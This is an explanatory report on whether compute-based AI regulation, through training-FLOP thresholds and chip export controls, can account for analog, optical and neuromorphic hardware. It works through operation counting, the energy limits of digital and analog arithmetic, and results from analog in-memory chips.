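# Analog and Other Non-Digital AI Hardware, and Whether Compute-Based Regulation Can Keep Up

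## What compute rules count and what non-digital hardware is

Governments regulate advanced AI partly by measuring the computation behind it. Laws in the European Union and California single out models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, and the United States restricts chip exports according to how fast the chips calculate. Nearly all of this computation runs on digital chips, which do arithmetic in discrete steps. Engineers are also building non-digital hardware, which represents numbers with an electric current, a beam of light or the phase of an oscillation, and uses the device's physical behaviour to produce the result. Such hardware might do some of the same work with less energy, but it is not always clear how many operations it performs, or whether "operation" is the right word for what it does.

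### Counting operations

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, which is an operation on numbers in floating-point format, the computer's version of scientific notation (some significant digits and an exponent). FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, likens the amount to the distance a car has travelled. Many writers use "FLOPs" for both, which is confusing because training laws set limits on the amount and export controls on the speed.

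Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights or parameters, and adds up the products. For example, a tiny layer might have three inputs (3, 5 and 2) and two outputs, with weights of 2, 1 and 3 for the first output and 1, 4 and 2 for the second.

- First output: 2×3 + 1×5 + 3×2 = 17
- Second output: 1×3 + 4×5 + 2×2 = 27

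Each weight is used in one multiplication, and the product is added to a running sum. Together these steps are called a multiply-accumulate (MAC), which by convention counts as two operations. Six weights therefore make six MACs, or 12 operations. The exact count is 10, because the first product in each sum has nothing to be added to, but the difference is negligible in a layer with thousands of inputs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives the general formula in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* as about 2·N·M FLOP for a layer with N inputs and M outputs. It also warns that some profiling software counts a multiply-add as one operation, because the chip executes it as a single instruction, so two counts of the same work can differ by a factor of two even on an ordinary digital chip.

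Using a trained model on new input is called inference. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in a standard dense model every token meets every weight once. That makes inference cost about 2 operations per parameter per token. Training starts with the same forward pass and then adds a backward pass, which works out how a small change in each weight would change the model's error. The backward pass needs two more matrix multiplications per layer: one gives the gradients for the weights, and the other gives the gradients for the layer's inputs, which the layer before it needs in turn. Each costs about as much as the forward pass, so the total is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 operations per parameter per token:

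C ≈ 6 · P · D

Here C is training compute (the total number of operations used to train the model), P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The rule appears in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-generating model, derives it the same way. Both treat attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another, as a separate term that grows with the length of the text. *Scaling Laws* finds this term small when the model's width exceeds about a twelfth of the context length.

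In a worked example from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10²² operations. The Commission also accepts a hardware-based method, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak FLOP/s of each chip and the share of that peak actually used. In the guidelines' example of this method, an image generator that took 200,000 hours on graphics processing units (GPUs, the usual chips for AI), at a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s and 50% utilisation, comes to about 10²³ operations.

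The two methods should give similar totals on GPUs. The first counts the arithmetic that the model's mathematics requires, regardless of the machine used. The second counts what the machine did and needs a peak FLOP/s for every unit, which an analog device may not have. Even for GPUs, the official figure can leave out some of the work done, because developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later, and the Commission lets them omit this recomputation. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, also recommends omitting it, on the ground that the repeated operations add nothing to the model's capability.

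### Precision

Numerical precision is the number of bits a computer uses for each number. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, and four bits only 16. Fewer bits mean smaller circuits and less data to move, so the same area of silicon can perform more operations per second. Developers have steadily moved to fewer bits. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) examined the formats used in 272 notable models and found that two 16-bit formats each took about three years to reach half of new models. In May 2025, 8-bit training was just emerging. Epoch thought it could become standard by around 2028, and that 4-bit training might follow if developers can keep it stable.

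Counts of training compute do not adjust for numerical precision. The European Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. The Frontier Model Forum gives the same advice and extends it to integer operations, arguing that the number of operations drives capability more than their precision does. A developer who switches from 16 to 8 bits can therefore buy more counted operations for the same money, but still reaches a training threshold at the same count. US export controls do account for precision, since their chip rating, total processing performance, multiplies speed by bit length.

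Engineers describe an analog device by its effective precision, the number of bits one can reliably read from a noisy result, because the device itself does not compute in bits.

### Why regulators chose compute

Ideally, a regulator would measure what a model can do. Training compute is a fairly good stand-in because developers have repeatedly found that more of it yields better models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reports that the compute behind notable systems doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. Data and algorithms matter too, but anyone can copy them at almost no cost.

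Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make computing hardware easier to govern. It is detectable because a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and sits in a building the size of several football fields. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, and developers can total the operations in a training run. Its supply chain is also concentrated. When they wrote, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs.

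Three kinds of rule build on these properties. Training thresholds place duties on developers whose models are trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act. Chip export controls restrict the sale of hardware above a set performance rating. Verification schemes, which are still proposals, would let outsiders check how much computation a developer or a state has used. *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size* points out that today's thresholds depend on developers' own reports, and rival states could not base a treaty on those.

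Non-digital hardware challenges all four properties, most directly quantifiability. Sastry and colleagues used "operations per second" instead of "floating-point operations per second" because they saw training moving to lower precision. That wording covers integer chips but not devices without discrete operations. They address alternative hardware in a footnote, describing optical computing as mostly speculative and neuromorphic (brain-inspired) chips as useful mainly for inference and still reliant on the silicon supply chain in the short term. They add that new hardware would not remove the need for computational power. This is probably right, but regulators would still need a unit for counting it. Later work has mostly left this gap open. For example, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to build compliance checks into chips, explicitly excludes neuromorphic,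 quantum and optical hardware.

### Digital and analog

A digital computer stores a number as a string of bits, each a voltage that the circuit reads as 0 or 1. Small disturbances do not cause errors, because the next circuit restores the voltage to a clean high or low. The steps are therefore exact and repeatable, and an engineer can count the multiplications a circuit has performed.

An analog computer represents a number by the size of a physical quantity, such as a voltage. To compute the tiny layer from before, an analog circuit applies voltages of 3, 5 and 2 units to three wires. Each wire connects to a shared output wire through a component, and the three components have conductances (the ease with which they let current through) of 2, 1 and 3. By Ohm's law, the current through each component is voltage times conductance, which gives 6, 5 and 6. These currents add up to 17 units on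 the shared wire. All three products exist at once, rather than being computed one after another, and they persist for as long as the voltages do.

Analog computation is noisy because nothing restores a current to its "correct" value, so 17 may come out as 16.8. An analog device also usually needs a digital-to-analog converter (DAC) to turn the incoming numbers into voltages or light, and an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) to turn the result back into bits. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (2025) identifies the power and chip area of these converters as a key overhead of optical processors. Analog hardware still attracts engineers because the weights can stay in place, stored as conductances, instead of moving back and forth between memory and processor. That movement has overtaken arithmetic as the main bottleneck for large AI systems, according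 to *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks* (2026).

| Hardware family | What carries the number | How the result comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Analog in-memory arrays | Voltage (input), conductance (weight), current or charge (output) | Currents add on a shared wire |
| Optical (photonic) | Intensity, amplitude or phase of light | Light is dimmed, split and made to interfere |
| Spiking (neuromorphic) | Timing and rate of brief pulses | Pulses build up in a circuit until it fires |
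| Oscillator | Phase of each oscillation relative to the others | Coupled oscillators settle into a pattern |
| Thermodynamic | Average and spread of a fluctuating quantity, such as a voltage | A noisy circuit relaxes, and a reader samples it |
| Mechanical and chemical | Deformation of a material, concentration of a substance | The material bends, or the substances react |

The last row is there for completeness. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a survey of physical neural computing, covers even microfluidic networks and living neural tissue, and concludes that no single substrate is best on every measure. Some of the uses it lists, such as biochemical decisions inside a sample, are very different from training a language model.

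### Unusual digital chips

Some unconventional chips are still digital. Low-precision chips compute with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, hard-wired chips have one particular model's weights built into their circuitry, and digital in-memory chips put ordinary logic gates inside or right beside the memory. All of them process bits, and an engineer could count their operations. In a hard-wired chip, multiplying by a constant known in advance can be reduced to a few additions, but the underlying mathematics still involves two operations per weight.

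People do confuse digital neuromorphic chips with non-digital ones. In *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) argue that compute thresholds are "inapplicable" to neuromorphic hardware and that powerful systems may slip past them. Their main example is NorthPole, an IBM chip that ran a 3-billion-parameter language model with lower latency and better energy efficiency than GPUs. But NorthPole is digital and used 4-bit integers in that test. Under the Commission's counting rule, each of those multiplications counts as much as one on a GPU, so the chip's efficiency does not remove any operations from the count. Some of its advantage may also have come from lower precision, because the GPUs in the comparison used 16-bit values for the signals passing between layers. The test also measured inference, which a training threshold does not cover.

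Kashif and colleagues have a stronger case with spiking networks, where a circuit acts only when a pulse arrives and engineers report spikes or "synaptic operations" instead of FLOP. But only some spiking chips are non-digital. Intel's Loihi, for instance, uses digital circuits, so each arriving pulse triggers additions that one could count, though fewer than in a conventional network of the same size.

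### Cheaper operations and uncounted work

One question about any new device is whether it makes counted operations cheaper. If an analog chip could do the 6·P·D operations of a training run with a tenth of the energy, the count would stay the same and the same models would cross the threshold. But more developers could afford to reach it, and the data centre would be smaller and harder to spot. Regulators already face a slower version of this change with GPUs. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates that the number of operations a dollar buys on GPUs doubles every two to two and a half years.

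A device may also do work that nobody counts. For the array of conductances, this is easy to fix by recording digital-equivalent operations, the number a digital computer would need for the same mathematical work. The tiny layer needs 12, whether digital logic or Ohm's law produces the 17 and the 27. A network of oscillators settling into a pattern is harder to count. A digital computer could simulate it by calculating every oscillator's phase at short intervals, but intervals a tenth as long would need ten times the operations, and a cleverer algorithm might find the final pattern without simulating the oscillators at all. The digital-equivalent count therefore depends on which of these methods the regulator picks as the reference.

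## Where computing energy goes and what physics allows

How much energy analog hardware can save depends on how digital chips use energy now, and arithmetic accounts for only part of that use. Engineers measure these small amounts of energy in picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) and femtojoules (fJ, thousandths of a picojoule). One watt is one joule per second.

### What a digital chip spends energy on

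*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects typical figures for the energy use of CMOS, the transistor technology behind nearly all digital chips. The last column below gives the equivalent for a single 16-bit number.

| Step | Typical energy | For one 16-bit number |
|---|---|---|
| One floating-point operation | about 150 fJ | 0.15 pJ |
| Moving data across the chip | 600 fJ per bit | about 10 pJ |
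| Reading external memory | about 5 pJ per bit | 80 pJ |
| Sending data to another chip | 1–10 pJ per bit | 16–160 pJ |

Reading a weight from external memory takes about 500 times as much energy as one operation on it. *SMART-AIMC* (2026), a design study for analog in-memory computing, uses a slightly lower figure of 3.97 pJ per bit for HBM2, a type of memory stacked beside the processor. At that rate, reading a 16-bit weight still takes 64 pJ.

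Chips save energy by using each number many times once they have fetched it. If a weight is used for only one token, the 64 pJ needed to fetch it goes toward a single MAC. If it is used for a batch of 1,000 tokens, the fetch energy per MAC drops to 0.064 pJ. Training processes many tokens at once, so fetching weights takes a smaller share of the energy than it does in a chatbot that writes one reply token by token.

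Multiplying these energy figures by a chip's peak rates gives an estimate of how its power is divided. Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 data-centre GPU, performs up to 4,000 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, according to Nvidia's preliminary datasheet for the Vera Rubin platform (2026). At 150 fJ per operation, the arithmetic would draw 600 W. The chip's memory delivers up to 22 terabytes per second, which at 3.97 pJ per bit would draw about 700 W. Its links to other GPUs carry 3.6 terabytes per second and would draw another 30 to 290 W. The datasheet's performance comparisons are based on 1,800 W per GPU, so a few hundred watts would remain for on-chip wires, control circuits and leakage. The estimate is rough because the energy figures come from older chips and few workloads push arithmetic, memory and links to their peaks together.

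Cooling and power conversion can leave only about 60% of a site's electricity for computing, according to Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*. Nvidia sells equipment meant to reduce these losses, so its example may be worse than typical. Nvidia specifies 40,000 GPUs in a 100-megawatt site for its newest design, Rubin, or 2.5 kW per GPU with everything at the site included.

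### Energy per multiply-accumulate

For comparisons with analog devices, the most useful baseline is the energy a whole digital chip uses per MAC. To get it, divide the chip's power by its dense throughput and double the result, because a MAC is two operations. (Dense figures count every multiplication. Manufacturers also quote higher "sparse" figures, which assume the chip can skip some of them.) The older H100 draws 700 W and performs about 989 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s:

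700 W ÷ 989 trillion FLOP/s ≈ 0.71 pJ per FLOP ≈ 1.4 pJ per MAC

This is a best case. At 50% utilisation, the share used in the European Commission's worked example, a chip still drawing full power would consume 2.8 pJ per useful MAC.

Rubin's power draw is less certain. The datasheet's comparisons use 1.8 kW, but *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, from Tom's Hardware, relays an unofficial claim that the rating rose to 2.3 kW. The table covers both figures, plus 2.5 kW for Rubin's share of a whole site's power.

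| Rubin number format | Dense peak, trillion FLOP/s | pJ per MAC at 1.8 kW | At 2.3 kW | At 2.5 kW (whole site) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4,000 | 0.90 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| 8-bit | 17,500 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 4-bit | 35,000 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

At 16 bits, the H100 uses 1.2 to 1.6 times as much energy per MAC as Rubin, depending on which power rating is right. The H100's 16-bit MACs use 11 to 14 times as much energy as Rubin's 4-bit ones. Most of Rubin's larger gain at 4 bits comes from using shorter numbers, so a 4-bit analog device has to use less than roughly 0.1 pJ per MAC to beat it. Comparing the device with the H100's 1.4 pJ would overstate its advantage.

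### How far digital chips can still improve

Physics sets a minimum energy for ordinary digital logic. Landauer's principle holds that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ J. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹ J, which is kT without the ln 2, but their ranges are so wide that the difference doesn't matter.) An H100 uses about 500 million times the Landauer minimum for each multiply-accumulate operation (MAC).

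No practical chip could close that gap, because a MAC erases many bits and each transistor needs a safety margin against random errors. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated how little energy a highly optimised CMOS chip could use. They estimated that a transistor releases between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ J of heat each time it switches. A 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, and a tenth of them switch in a typical step, which gives 30 switches per operation. They allowed up to 3,000 to account for control circuits and other overhead. Real chips have a lot of overhead. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle, while a 16-bit multiplier alone might need 4,800.

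They then added the energy of charging the wires, which depends on wire length, capacitance (the charge a wire takes up per volt) and the square of the voltage. Capacitance per centimetre barely changed in the industry's roadmaps between 2007 and 2022. They drew values at random from all these ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, or about 0.4 fJ per MAC.

To compare this limit with the H100, they assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, since a simple multiplier needs four times the gates when the numbers are twice as long. That leaves room for a 207-fold improvement at 16 bits. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way, so 40-fold to 1,000-fold is plausible. Rubin has already achieved a little of this improvement. At 1.8 kW, it could still improve by a factor of about 130 at 16 bits and 240 at 4 bits before reaching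 the same limit.

The estimate is optimistic in that its wire lengths cover the inside of an arithmetic unit but not the trip to external memory, which often uses more energy. It also applies only to conventional chips, because Ho and colleagues excluded analog, optical and in-memory designs, as well as reversible logic, which recovers the energy stored in a circuit instead of releasing it all as heat.

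Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, they write that digital computers are "about to hit fundamental physical boundaries" in density, speed and power. They note that clock speeds have stalled for two decades and that further shrinking will be harder and more expensive. But they give no figure for how much improvement is still possible, and several of them work for anabrid, a company that makes analog computers. The two views are partly compatible, because progress could become too expensive well before it reaches a physical limit. Still, a factor of 200 leaves a lot of room for improvement, and analog hardware will have to compete with digital chips that keep getting better.

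### Why analog is cheap only at low precision

Physics also sets a minimum energy for analog circuits, which rises steeply with precision. An analog circuit can store a number as a voltage between 0 and V on a capacitor, a component that holds charge. Heat moves the electrons randomly, so the voltage fluctuates with a variance of kT/C, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and C is the capacitance. A larger capacitor reduces this noise but takes more energy to charge.

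To represent b bits, the circuit must divide its voltage range into 2^b steps, each V/2^b wide. Rounding to the nearest step introduces quantization noise, an error with a variance of one-twelfth of the step width squared. A reasonable design makes the thermal noise no larger than this rounding error:

kT/C = V² / (12 · 2^(2b))

Solving for C gives 12 kT · 2^(2b) / V². Charging a capacitor from a power supply takes an energy of C · V², so the voltage cancels out:

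E ≈ 12 kT · 2^(2b)

Each extra bit therefore quadruples the energy, while the energy for digital computation grows much more slowly. The table compares this bound with the digital limit from Ho and colleagues, which is scaled by the square of the number of bits, as they suggest.

| Bits | Analog bound from thermal noise | Estimated digital limit per MAC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.013 fJ | 0.4 fJ |
| 8 | 3.3 fJ | 1.7 fJ |
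| 12 | 0.8 pJ (800 fJ) | 3.8 fJ |
| 16 | about 210 pJ (210,000 fJ) | 6.8 fJ |

If both technologies reached their limits, analog would use about one-thirtieth as much energy as digital at 4 bits, more than digital at 8 bits, and far too much to compete at 16 bits. The crossover lies between 7 and 8 bits, give or take roughly one bit because the digital estimate is uncertain.

The analog bound applies to each output the circuit reads, and one output can be the sum of many products. If 1,000 currents or charges add up on a wire and the circuit reads the total to 8 bits, the 3.3 fJ is spread over 1,000 MACs, or 0.0033 fJ each. This sharing is one of the main attractions of analog hardware, but the full saving is available only if the network tolerates a coarse reading of the total. Positive and negative deviations in a long sum partly cancel, so typical totals fall within a small part of the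 voltage range, and the circuit needs finer steps to tell them apart.

*Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference* (Murmann, 2021) works this out for an array with 1,152 inputs per sum. To meet the paper's accuracy requirement, the converter needs about 5 more bits than the inputs, so 4-bit inputs require a 9-bit reading. The extra bits multiply the energy bound by about 1,000, which cancels the saving from sharing it among 1,152 MACs and leaves the energy per MAC close to the unshared figure in the table.

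Murmann's analysis also supports the derivation by finding that one more bit needs four times the capacitance and energy once thermal noise dominates. His formula for real converters has a term that grows at the same rate but is about 20 times larger than the bound. Thermal noise is hardly a constraint at 4 bits, because the bound requires a capacitor of only 0.013 femtofarads at 1 volt, while Murmann assumes 0.5 femtofarads for a practical one. He estimates that logic gates, capacitors and converters together use 3.8 fJ per 4-bit MAC, about 300 times the bound.

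That is still far below Rubin's 100 fJ, but the comparison is unfair because Murmann's figure covers only the array, while Rubin's covers a whole chip with its memory. Beyond 8 bits, Murmann's estimate exceeds 200 fJ, which digital designs could already match, and he expects analog to struggle above 6 or 7 bits. Analog also gains little with 1-bit numbers, because digital circuits become so simple that Murmann found they came close to mixed analog-digital ones. Analog's best opportunity is therefore around 4 bits.

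*Analog Versus Digital* (Sarpeshkar, 1998) reached a compatible conclusion while comparing electronics with the brain. It proposed that the most efficient computation mixes analog and digital and spreads information over many wires, with an optimal signal-to-noise ratio on each. The formula shows why this could help. Carrying 8 bits on one wire takes at least 3.3 fJ, but splitting them into two 4-bit halves on two wires takes 0.025 fJ, or 128 times less. Each added wire needs its own circuitry, though, so past some point further splitting no longer saves energy.

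Circuit studies tend to confirm that analog is more efficient at low precision, though it uses far more energy than the thermal bound. In *Exploiting Inherent Error-Resiliency of Neuromorphic Computing to achieve Extreme Energy-Efficiency* (2018), a 3-bit analog MAC was more efficient than a digital one at every frequency. An 8-bit analog MAC used about 0.9 pJ, some 270 times the thermal bound, and was more efficient than digital only below 1 MHz, less than a thousandth of a GPU's clock speed. *Analog/Mixed-Signal Hardware Error Modeling* is more discouraging. Its model predicts that, if converters dominate energy use, an analog chip needs at least 300 fJ per MAC to run ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, with less than 0.4% loss of accuracy. Rubin's 8-bit MACs already use less energy than that.

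Floating-point numbers complicate this slightly, because some of their bits encode a number's size instead of its precision. *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization* (2026) modelled an analog MAC with an extra stage to handle floating-point formats. In the model, energy depended mainly on the signal-to-quantization-noise ratio, and the stage added 4 bits of input range at no extra energy when that ratio was 35 decibels, or about 5.5 bits of precision. If a chip confirms this, the b in the formula should stand for the number of significant digits a calculation needs, and an 8-bit floating-point format would be less of an obstacle than its length suggests. Optical devices have their own noise limits, partly because light arrives as discrete photons.

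### What a cheaper multiplication does for the whole system

Even a spectacular gain in matrix multiplication leaves the rest of the machine as it was. Suppose matrix multiplication takes 70% of a system's energy and a new device makes it 100 times cheaper. That 70% shrinks to 0.7%, but the other 30% remains, so the system now uses 30.7% of the original energy. It has become about 3.3 times more efficient. Making the multiplication completely free would barely change this figure. (Computer architects call this Amdahl's law.)

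The result depends heavily on what the device replaces. The multiply and the add in each MAC use 150 fJ each, which together is only about a fifth of the H100's 1.4 pJ per MAC. An analog circuit that replaced the multipliers and adders but still fetched every weight from memory would make the chip at most about 1.3 times more efficient, even if the circuit itself used no energy. To affect 70% of the energy, the circuit must also eliminate most of the data movement.

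Murmann describes a small 64-by-64 analog array whose calculated efficiency fell by a factor of about 4.5 once its designers included the energy for reaching external buffers. He thought a 5- to 10-fold advantage over custom digital hardware was possible in a realistic setting only if designers took every part of the system into account. By the arithmetic above, a 5-fold gain requires the new device to take over work that accounts for at least 80% of the system's energy use, and a 10-fold gain requires at least 90%.

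A regulator who looks for data centres by their power draw would see a 100-megawatt site drop to about 31 megawatts in the 70% example, assuming cooling power falls in proportion. That is still more than the 25 megawatts that Sastry and colleagues gave for the chips in their example of an easily detectable cluster.

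## Analog arrays that multiply inside memory

The most developed analog hardware for neural networks stores the weights in a grid of memory cells and multiplies there. If the whole model fits on the chip, it doesn't have to fetch weights from external memory, which saves the energy a GPU uses to do so, about 64 pJ per 16-bit weight. The inputs and outputs still have to pass through converters.

### One product through the array

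Engineers call the grid a crossbar. The row wires carry the inputs, the column wires collect the outputs, and a memory cell joins each row to each column where they cross. The tiny layer with inputs 3, 5 and 2 needs three rows and two columns of conductances, one column for each output. The same row voltages drive both columns, so the outputs 17 and 27 appear at the same time. An array with 512 rows and 512 columns completes 262,144 MACs in one step.

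*A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh et al., 2022) describes the circuitry that a working array needs around it. The IBM chip has 64 cores, each with a 256-by-256 array. A circuit turns each 8-bit input into a voltage pulse whose length, not height, represents the number. An analog-to-digital converter on every output line measures the resulting current. A digital unit then corrects the reading for known errors, applies the layer's activation function, rounds the result to 8 bits and sends it on.

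IBM rates the chip at up to 63.1 TOPS (trillion operations per second), counting two digital-equivalent operations for every weight in every pass. One pass through all 64 cores comes to 64 cores × 65,536 weights × 2 operations, or 8.4 million operations, so the rating implies a pass every 133 nanoseconds.

Layers of large models are much bigger than one array. A 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, a common size in language models with 8 billion parameters, fills 64 arrays of 512 by 512. Each output is the sum of partial results from eight arrays. A converter has to read and round each partial result before digital logic can add them.

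### Signed weights and extra bits

A conductance can't be negative, but about half of a network's weights are. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) describes two common solutions. One stores each weight in two cells and subtracts the second cell's current from the first's, so a weight of −3 is stored as conductances of 0 and 3. The other adds a fixed offset to every weight. With an offset of 4, the −3 becomes 1, and the circuit later subtracts 4 times the sum of the inputs. The offset method needs fewer cells, but an error in the subtracted amount shifts every output in the array.

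Inputs can be negative too. IBM's chip has a fast mode that reverses the read voltage for negative inputs and handles every combination of signs in one pass. A more accurate mode handles the four combinations in separate passes, which takes about four times as long and cuts energy efficiency to about a quarter. Le Gallo and colleagues ran all their experiments in the accurate mode.

Designers get extra bits by splitting numbers. An 8-bit weight of 183 equals 11 × 16 + 7, so two 4-bit cells can hold 11 and 7, and digital logic multiplies the first column's reading by 16 before adding the second. Designers can also split inputs. A circuit that sends an 8-bit input one bit at a time only has to switch each row on or off, so its DAC is trivial. But it needs eight readings instead of one, and digital logic has to multiply them by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 before adding them.

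### What the converters cost

Suppose one reading takes 1 pJ. In an array with 512 rows, each reading covers 512 MACs, so the reading energy is about 2 fJ per MAC. With 64 rows, it is about 16 fJ. Sending the 8 input bits one at a time multiplies this energy by 8, and splitting each weight over two cells doubles it again.

| Rows in the array | Whole input at once | 8 input bits, one at a time | Also with weights split in two |
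|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2 fJ per MAC | 16 fJ | 31 fJ |
| 256 | 4 fJ | 31 fJ | 63 fJ |
| 64 | 16 fJ | 125 fJ | 250 fJ |

The converters alone in the 64-row array in the last column would use more energy per 8-bit MAC than the whole Rubin chip, which uses 210 fJ.

Taller arrays are a limited remedy because wires have resistance, so the voltage drops along a long one. Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2024), in *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models*, kept their arrays to 64 by 64 for this reason. Taller arrays also produce longer sums, which need finer readings. In Murmann's 1,152-input example, this cancelled the saving from sharing a converter.

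The 1 pJ is only an illustration, and real arrays use energy in many other ways. At its best rating of 9.76 TOPS per watt, IBM's chip used 205 fJ per MAC, or about 52 pJ for each 256-input sum, with everything on the chip included.

Many designs save energy with coarse converters of 4 to 8 bits. A 4-bit converter has 16 levels, and the designer must choose the range they cover. Widening the range to avoid cutting off large outputs makes the rounding of small ones coarser. The columns of an array usually share one range, because separate ranges would need reference circuits about as large as the converters. A single column with unusually large outputs can therefore require a wider range that makes the readings of all the other columns less precise.

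### What holds the weights

The memory cell determines how precisely the chip stores weights, how long they stay accurate and how easily the chip can replace them. The table includes flash because *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used it to test an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Cell | What stores the weight | Precision and drift | Writing | Manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
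| Phase-change memory | Mix of crystalline and glassy material | About 3 to 4 bits; conductance falls over time | Current pulses, with a check after each | IBM adds it to the wiring layers of a 14 nm chip |
| Resistive memory (ReRAM) | Conducting path through a thin film | About 4 bits after a day in simulation; also drifts | Voltage pulses; heavy rewriting wears it out | Commercial production has begun to offer it |
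| Flash | Charge trapped in a transistor | Errors of about 15% of a weight's size in Feng's test | Slow, so best done once | 28 nm flash die bonded to a 12 nm logic die |
| SRAM with capacitors | Ordinary digital bits; capacitors form the sum | Exact and free of drift; errors arise in the sum and its reading | Fast, but power loss erases it | Standard chip process; large cells |
| Gain cell | Charge on a small capacitor | 3 bits; leaks away in milliseconds | One 10-nanosecond pulse | Simulated in 28 nm; a denser version needs newer transistor materials |

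Writing a weight into IBM's phase-change cells is slow. The chip sends a current pulse, reads the conductance, adjusts the next pulse and repeats for up to 30 rounds until the value is close enough. The resulting precision was comparable to that of a digital chip with weights of about 3 bits when one device held each weight, and between 3 and 4 bits when two did. *High Precision Close to Analog Programming of PCM Cells* reports that accumulating readings during the checking step raised the effective precision on a 28 nm chip from STMicroelectronics. Slow writing matters little for inference, since the weights don't change, but much more for training.

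The conductances then drift according to a power law:

G(t) = G(t₀) · (t/t₀)^−ν

Here G(t₀) is the conductance at an early time t₀, and ν is the drift exponent. With ν = 0.05, a cell would keep 57% of its one-second conductance after a day. Exponents differ from cell to cell, and a neighbour with ν = 0.03 would keep 71%, so two weights that started out equal would differ by a quarter. Scaling up the chip's results would correct the drift if every cell had the same exponent, but it can't correct these differences, so the operator eventually has to write the weights again.

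SRAM avoids drift but takes up much more room. Le Gallo and colleagues judged in 2022 that existing designs could not hold more than 10 megabytes, or about 20 million 4-bit weights, in a reasonable area. For a larger model, the chip has to stream weights in from external memory, which loses part of the advantage of computing in memory.

### Networks measured on real chips

Le Gallo and colleagues tested their chip on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures 32 pixels wide in ten classes, using a network with 1.9 million weights. It classified 92.81% correctly, compared with 93.67% in software. An image-captioning network with 4.1 million weights, which used all 64 cores, matched its software version. The researchers had trained both networks with artificial noise to make them tolerate the chip's errors. IBM Research called it the first analog chip tested to be "as adept at computer vision AI tasks as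 digital counterparts", which is a broad claim to base on such small pictures.

IBM's other 2023 chip handled a larger task. *An analog AI chip for energy efficient speech recognition and transcription* reported that a speech-transcription network with over 45 million weights came close to its software accuracy when run on five chips, each with 35 million phase-change devices. In 2025, *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* reported running a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on a single chip. Its 12 layers share 7.1 million weights, and its average score on seven language tasks was 1.8% below the digital reference.

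These networks are hundreds of times smaller than a modest language model. At the density of the speech chips, a model with 8 billion weights would need about 890 chips. The 64-core chip holds 4.2 million weights on 144 square millimetres, so the same model would need about 1,900 of them, or a quarter of a square metre of silicon. Le Gallo and colleagues write that analog chips need denser cells, perhaps in stacked layers, to compete strongly with digital ones.

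### Language models

Most research on larger models therefore simulates the analog errors on GPUs. In March 2026, *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* noted that earlier tests of analog language models had covered only about 1 to 3 billion parameters. Later work reached 14 billion.

An ordinary pretrained model can fail completely on such hardware. Karfakis and Gupta simulated how Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, would perform on resistive-memory arrays with 6-bit converters one day after its weights were written. Its average score on four multiple-choice tests fell from 74.4% to 27.0%, barely better than guessing.

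One remedy is to train the model to tolerate errors. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, retrained two language models, Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B, to work with analog noise and low-precision inputs and outputs. The retrained models performed about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs. The drawback is that the retraining used billions of tokens.

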